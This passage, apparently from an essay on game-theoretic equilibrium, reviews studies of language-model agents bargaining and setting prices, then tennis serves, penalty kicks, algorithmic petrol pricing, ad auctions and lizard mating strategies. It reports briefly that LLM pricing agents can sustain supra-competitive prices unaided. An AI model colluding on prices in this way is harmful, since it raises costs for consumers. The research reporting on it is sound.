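The first row is an easy test because in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as success. In the other two rows, Kang described the cooperative equilibrium in the instructions and told the model that its opponent might well follow it. Even with this help, the model did not keep to the cooperative path when it answered directly or predicted one move ahead.

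In the third method, the model only chose a description of its opponent from a list. An ordinary program then simulated the possible replies and selected the best. The program therefore supplied most of the second ability, so the simulations are better evidence for the logic of the theorem than for the claim that language models meet its conditions unaided.

Other evidence on that claim is mixed. Kang cites research suggesting that language models update roughly as Bayesian learners do when their surroundings stay the same. But he also cites a 2026 study by Khurram Yamin and others in which models' decisions did not fit the probabilities they stated. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly predicted what an alternating partner would do but failed to act on the prediction. These failures do not refute the second condition, which concerns only the long run, but researchers have yet to show that models overcome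 them with experience.

### Setting prices

The price contest in Kang's simulations resembles the markets in which Q-learners kept prices high. Each firm can charge its regular price, run a promotion or start a price war. In the single-round equilibrium, both firms run promotions. If the firms care enough about the future, they can instead take turns running promotions and punish any departure with two rounds of price war. With known payoffs, Qwen 3.5-27B always kept to this arrangement when it used the planning program and never did without it.

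Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models setting prices for competing firms can, on their own, keep those prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affect how high the prices go.

The effect of wording can be consistent with the equilibrium prediction, because the repeated pricing game has many equilibria and a phrase in the instructions could lead both firms to expect the same one. But the wording might also change a model's objective or how thoroughly it searches for a better price. Researchers could tell these cases apart by fixing one model's pricing behaviour and searching for the most profitable reply to it, as they have done with Q-learners. Even if each model plays a best reply, an economist who knows the costs and demand cannot predict the price without also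 knowing the prompt.

### Patience and delay in bargaining

Bargaining theory makes more precise predictions than the theory of repeated pricing. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks in value with every refusal. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the fractions of its value that the sum keeps for the first and second player, respectively, after one round of delay. A more patient player has a higher δ.

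Each proposer offers the other just what the other could get by waiting. If x is the first player's share when she proposes, and z is the second player's share when he proposes, then

1 − x = δ₂z and 1 − z = δ₁x

Solving these gives the result that *Information Bargaining* (2025) states:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both players have a δ of 0.9, the first gets about 53 percent. If the second player's δ falls to 0.8, the first gets about 71 percent. The players agree immediately in either case, since both can foresee the results of delay.

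In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a related game. A buyer and a seller negotiate over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. Some delay can be rational because the seller may learn something about demand from a refusal. Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium in which both sides draw correct conclusions from each other's offers and compared it with 9,840 negotiations between models.

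The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and their contracts achieved 95.4 percent of the possible joint gain before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The extra bargaining used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain, depending on how patient the two sides were.

Each developer's strongest models bargained for longer than its weakest ones but found better contracts. They achieved 98.9 percent of the possible gain, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest. The strongest models also never accepted a contract that lost them money. In 19.2 percent of the weakest models' negotiations, one side accepted such a contract, although it would have been better off refusing. Avoiding a clear loss is the theory's minimum requirement for a negotiator, and here whether models met it depended on how capable they were.

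Patience had the largest effect on how the models divided the gain, as Rubinstein's theory predicts. It accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced. In Rubinstein's game, a player always benefits from being thought more patient, but with the language models, the best level of patience to write into the instructions depended on the role and the model. Agents that seem patient may get better terms, but their user still loses from any delay.

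The theory does not explain why the division also depended on the model's developer. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's, although the payoffs were the same. When models from different developers met, swapping the roles of buyer and seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

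More capable models bargained better than weaker ones from the same family. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent of the gain and one using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. Between families, capability predicted results poorly, since Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other developers' models.

Removing conversation also changed the division. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent when the agents could exchange only numbers. With Google's stronger models, the division shifted in the seller's favour. Predicting the division therefore required knowing which models were bargaining and whether they could talk, as well as the payoffs.

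Weak opening offers may account for some of these differences. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small OpenAI models with people in a negotiation where any price from 225,000 to 235,000 dollars would benefit both sides. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash bargaining solution is 230,000. People reliably settled around that figure. When the agents could exchange only numbers, all the model buyers opened at 225,000. Even the more assertive model sellers asked for only 227,500 to 228,000. A seller who opens there has already given up more than half of the available gain.

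### Bargaining for people

People who use a model to negotiate can choose its manner as well as its aims. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition to find which instructions work. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote instructions, and their agents carried out 182,812 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score the instructions for how much they stressed warmth and dominance. Warmth was one of the main determinants of success. Dominance helped agents claim more value in the deals they reached, but had no significant effect on several other outcomes.

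Tone has no direct role in Nash's or Rubinstein's theory, because a friendly message changes neither side's payoffs. But it could still affect the outcome by making a model more likely to reveal its preferences or keep negotiating. Models may also respond to warmth because they learn from human text, in which people do. If so, a model trained mainly to win negotiations might be less affected by tone, and the advantage of being friendly could fade.

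Instructions about tone made little difference in a smaller trial with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude beforehand what they wanted to buy or sell. The models then bargained without consulting the employees. In the version that counted, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

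Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Anthropic did not design the market to be especially competitive, so aggressive bargaining could still help elsewhere.

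The strength of the model had a clearer effect. In two of the four versions of the market it ran, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

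In the Nash bargaining solution, skill has no effect, because the division depends only on each side's gains and on what each would have without a deal. The solution also assumes that both sides know these values. In the employees' market, nobody knew how much the others valued an item, so an agent could lose by asking for too little. Haiku offered a laboratory-grown ruby for 40 dollars, and a buyer negotiated it down to 35. Opus asked 60 for the same ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to 65. The other buyers gave the Opus seller a better alternative to any single deal, and in bargaining theory this also raises the price.

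The employees were largely unaware of what a weak agent cost them. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people noticed such losses, they would replace weak agents, and competition might gradually bring prices closer to what skilled bargainers would agree on, but this is unlikely to happen while users are so unaware of them.

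## Observation in sport, markets and nature

Professional athletes soon find out when their strategy is bad, unlike the employees in Anthropic's market, who did not notice when a weak agent cost them money. A tennis player with predictable serves loses points within minutes to an opponent whose income depends on anticipating them. Sport is therefore a good place to look for equilibrium among people who do not calculate it, but researchers cannot set the payoffs and often see only one side's choices.

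### Serving left or right

In tennis, the server starts each point by hitting the ball into a box across the net, usually towards its left or right edge. Fast serves leave the receiver so little time that he has to lean one way before he knows where the ball is going. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) treats this as a game like matching pennies and gives an invented but realistic example of the server's chance of winning the point.

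| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Server aims left | 58 percent | 79 percent |
| Server aims right | 73 percent | 49 percent |

In equilibrium the receiver expects left two thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65 percent of points with either serve. In a real match nobody can observe what the receiver expected, and nobody knows the four percentages, so Walker and Wooders could not calculate the equilibrium mix. They tested two of its consequences instead:

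1. The server wins equally often with serves to the left and to the right.
2. The directions form no pattern over time, because a receiver could exploit one.

If the server's two actions succeed equally often, that is evidence about the receiver, because the receiver's mix makes the two actions equally good, as in the unequal pennies game.

Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 serves from videotapes of ten important men's tennis matches. The payoffs depend on who is serving and from which half of the court, so each match contains four separate games in the game-theoretic sense, 40 in all. Success rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly in only one of the 40, while chance alone would produce about two such differences. When they applied the same test to 50 students who had played a card game in a laboratory, 10 showed significant differences, while chance would account for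 two or three.

The second prediction failed because the players changed direction too often, as people generally do when they try to be random. Walker and Wooders suggest that a player's sense of the right mix "may be only subconscious", and that opponents keep it accurate by exploiting mistakes. Elster could accept this as a mechanism, but it evidently does not correct every mistake.

### What a small sample can hide

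In one of the ten matches, when serving from one half of the court, Mats Wilander won 80 percent of points when he served left and 63 percent when he served right. This gap was not statistically significant, because he had served left only 20 times. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) reports that the win rates on left and right serves differed by at least 5 percentage points in 29 of the 40 games.

Walker and Wooders used simulations to work out how large a departure from equilibrium their test could detect. If receivers in the example expected left half the time instead of two thirds, servers would win 68.5 percent of points on the left and 61 percent on the right, and the test would detect the departure only 58 percent of the time. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reports that if receivers expected left 60 percent of the time, the detection rate would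 be less than 9 percent. Such a test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time even when play is at equilibrium.

Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, because cameras had tracked the ball in 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. With 465,262 serves and a better test, they could usually have detected a gap of less than one percentage point between the win rates for left and right serves. They found almost no gap among the men. On first serves from the right half of the court, for example, men won 65.0 percent of points when they served left and 64.7 percent when they served right. For women the figures were 57.9 and 56.6 percent.

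The new test includes a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success only once for men's first serves, but in 45 percent of runs for women's. The difference came from the receivers' ability. Servers did equally well on both sides against women ranked 17th or higher. The test clearly rejected equal success for serves to lower-ranked women, although these players were still among the best in the world.

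Gauriot and colleagues suspect that selection is harsher in men's tennis, where serves are faster and about twice as many first serves go past the receiver untouched as in women's. A man who guesses badly may never reach the courts with cameras, whereas a woman can recover later in the point. This resembles Satz and Ferejohn's argument that rational-choice theory works best under tight constraints. But the data do not show whether weak receivers drop out or learn to guess better.

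Both sexes still changed direction too often. If a player serves equally often to each side and has just served right, the estimates imply that a man will serve right again 42 percent of the time and a woman 34 percent. With the payoffs in the example, a receiver who fully exploited the men's pattern would cut the server's success rate from 64 to about 63 percent, and one who fully exploited the women's pattern would cut it to about 61 percent. Higher-ranked men switched less, but ranking made no difference among women. In a comment on *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Hsu, Huang and Tang had found no pattern over time in a much smaller sample.

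### Harder tests for the best players

Some recent studies reject equilibrium even for the top male players. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) added serves aimed at the receiver's body to the analysis and allowed a serve's success to depend on the two serves before it. They also analysed whole service games, in which one player serves until somebody has at least four points and a lead of two. Small advantages add up over such a game, so a server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises his chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent.

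With these changes, the three directions were not equally good for most of the elite players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the best reply to Djokovic's current play would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game from 71 to 91.5 percent. Players seemed to choose sensibly given what they believed about their serves, but some of those beliefs were wrong. Patterns over time need not be mistakes, because equilibrium play can contain a pattern if repeating a serve makes it easier to hit or easier to return.

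The calculated gains assume that the receiver does not adapt. This is the right assumption for testing Nash equilibrium, but in a match Djokovic would soon notice the change. A best reply calculated from estimated success rates also tends to look better than it is. The gains remained in simulations that allowed for errors in the estimates, but nobody has tried the new strategies on court, and nobody should rely on an improvement of 20 percentage points until someone does. Anderson and colleagues agree with Gauriot and colleagues that better players come closer to equilibrium. The average relative gain was 15 percent for the most elite pairs and 26 percent for all pairs, although servers who already win most of their games have less room to improve.

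*Minimax Under Pressure* examined ten of the best servers of 2010 to 2015 and separated ordinary points from critical ones, such as those on which the server could lose the game. Most of the players used their best serves more often on critical points. On ordinary points from the left half of the court, John Isner won 72 percent with wide serves and 65 percent with serves down the middle, yet he served down the middle more often. When the researchers pooled all the points, most of the evidence against equilibrium disappeared.

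Isner may have had good reason to save his best serve for the most important points, if opponents get used to a serve. Each serve would then affect later points, so the points would not be separate repeats of one game, and equal success on each would be the wrong prediction. The study also pooled matches against different opponents whom the researchers judged comparable, so some of the differences could come from the opponents.

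Researchers may also be wrong about what players want. A tennis player gets a second serve if the first misses, and has to decide how much risk to take with each. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, argues that many professionals serve too cautiously to win as many points as possible because they enjoy winning long rallies. In his model a player maximises

p + (β − 1)m

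where p is the chance of winning the point and m is the chance of winning it in a rally. A player with a β of 1 cares only about winning. Dupuy estimated a β above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and the difference was statistically significant for 76 of them. This taste costs a player about 0.4 percentage points of success on serve, which adds up to 2.4 points in the chance of winning a match and about 33,000 dollars in expected prize money at a tournament like the US Open.

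Dupuy assumes that players maximise perfectly, so his method counts any excess caution as enjoyment of rallies. A player who overestimates how often a risky serve would miss would get the same β as one who enjoys rallies. Anderson and colleagues explain poor choices by mistaken beliefs, but it is hard to tell these from unusual goals using serve data alone. One test could be to show cautious servers their own statistics, since only those who had misjudged the risk should then change their serves.

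### Penalty kicks and a return to the laboratory

Penalty kicks in football are simpler than serves, because the result is known at once. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper must pick a side as the kicker strikes it. Palacios-Huerta (*Professionals Play Minimax*, 2003) collected 1,417 penalties, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. The kicker scored about 95 percent of the time when he and the goalkeeper chose opposite sides. When they chose the same side, he scored 55 percent of the time on the goalkeeper's left and 71 percent on the right.

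Palacios-Huerta tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken or faced at least 30 penalties. Only two of the kickers had significantly different success rates on the two sides, and about one would be expected by chance. The footballers' choices also showed no pattern over time, unlike those of tennis players. They may find it easier to avoid patterns because a player's penalties can be weeks apart, so he feels less need to alternate.

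The tests for individual kickers are weak, though. With 20 kicks to each side, luck alone produces a gap of 13 percentage points or more between the two scoring rates about a third of the time. In Palacios-Huerta's whole sample, players scored with roughly 76 percent of kicks to the goalkeeper's left and 82 percent of those to the right. A gap of that size in one player's record could not be distinguished from luck. In the whole sample, it doesn't itself violate equilibrium, since different players took the kicks. Gauriot and colleagues add that a kicker usually meets a different goalkeeper each time, and the equilibrium mix depends on both players.

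If athletes have learned a general skill of mixing, they should be able to use it outside their sport. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players play an abstract laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals came very close to equilibrium, with no pattern in their choices over time, while students did not. But Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result in 2010 with professional poker players, bridge players and American soccer players.

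John Wooders argued in the same year that even the original data did not fit equilibrium. A player who randomises will overuse some actions by chance, just as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 50 by about four. Wooders found that the professionals' totals were closer to the predicted ones than random play would typically produce. Those who had overused a card in the first half of a session tended to underuse it in the second, whereas random choices do not depend on earlier ones.

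Expertise in backward induction does not seem to transfer either. Gauriot and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which expert chess players, who are used to planning many moves ahead, played the centipede game much like students. This fits the population interpretation of equilibrium better than the reasoning interpretation. Long practice against opponents who punish mistakes can bring people close to equilibrium in one game without teaching them to find it in another.

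### Petrol stations with pricing software

Simulated Q-learners keep prices high, but it is hard to tell whether commercial pricing programs do the same, because firms seldom disclose what they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. A station that had changed its price four times a day for years and suddenly began changing it nine times, for instance, had probably installed a program. Most of the abrupt changes they found happened around the time the software spread.

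A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, so a later rise in margins would be weak evidence that the software caused it. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption by brand headquarters, which makes a station more likely to adopt but should not depend on conditions in that station's neighbourhood.

Assad's 2020 working paper reported these effects on margins:

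| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Station without competitors adopts | No increase |
| Station with competitors adopts | 9 percent increase on average |
| One of two competing stations adopts | No change |
| Both of two competing stations adopt | 28 percent increase |

A 28 percent rise would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10 cents. If the software had raised margins only by judging demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The gain therefore seems to come from weaker competition, as one would expect from the simulations.

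The study measures how margins changed, not how far they were from an equilibrium, so it does not show whether the programs punish price cuts or have merely not learned that undercutting is profitable. Nobody outside the firms can test this by freezing one program and retraining its rival. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise the possibility that a software supplier serves as a hub through which its customers coordinate. In that case, the programs may not have learned anything about each other.

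### Advertisers who may still be learning

Economists who study auctions often assume equilibrium. When companies bid to show their advertisements beside search results, outsiders can see a bid but not what a click is worth to the bidder. The usual method is to treat every bid as a best reply and work backwards to the value that would make it one. If the advertiser is still learning, this gives the wrong value.

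In 2015, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos proposed a weaker assumption than equilibrium and applied it to data from Microsoft's search advertising. They assumed only that an advertiser's regret is low, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned her much more over the whole period. Suppose her bids brought her 100 clicks a day for 50 dollars, and the auction records show how many clicks she would have received, and at what cost, with each of two fixed bids.

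| | Clicks a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual bids | 100 | 50 dollars |
| A higher fixed bid | 120 | 80 dollars |
| A lower fixed bid | 80 | 34 dollars |

The higher bid would have cost the advertiser 1.50 dollars for each extra click, and the lower bid would have saved her 80 cents for each click lost. If she has no regret about not using either bid, a click is worth between 80 cents and 1.50 dollars to her. If she may have a regret of up to 4 dollars a day, the range widens to between 60 cents and 1.70 dollars.

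The economist thus gets a range of values instead of a single figure, but can use the method even if bids have not settled. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid had saved 32 dollars, a click would have to be worth both at least 1.60 dollars and at most 1.50. The advertiser's regret would then be at least 1 dollar a day, whatever a click was worth to her. The method can therefore reveal poor learning, provided that the value of a click stays constant. An advertiser whose clicks are worth more in December than in June may look like a poor learner when she is only adjusting her bids to that change, so Elster's demand for stable goals applies to this method too.

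### Lizards that play rock-paper-scissors

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue males hold smaller ones and guard their females closely. Yellow males look like females and slip into other males' territories to mate. Orange males can take females from blue males, and blue males can keep yellow males out. Yellow males can sneak past orange males, which have too much ground to watch.

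Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that the shares of the three colours had oscillated over six years in the field. Each colour spread when it was rare and gave way to another once it became common. They also estimated the payoffs from field data, and a model based on these estimates predicted such oscillations.

A male inherits his throat colour and cannot switch to whichever colour is doing best, so the population adjusts only through selection. The mix of colours cycles around the equilibrium and need not match it in any particular year. A biologist who counted throats for a single season might therefore find mostly blue males and mistakenly conclude that the prediction was wrong.

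Six years is too short a period to tell whether the swings are shrinking, steady or growing, because the three look much alike over one or two cycles, especially when weather and chance also affect how many lizards survive.
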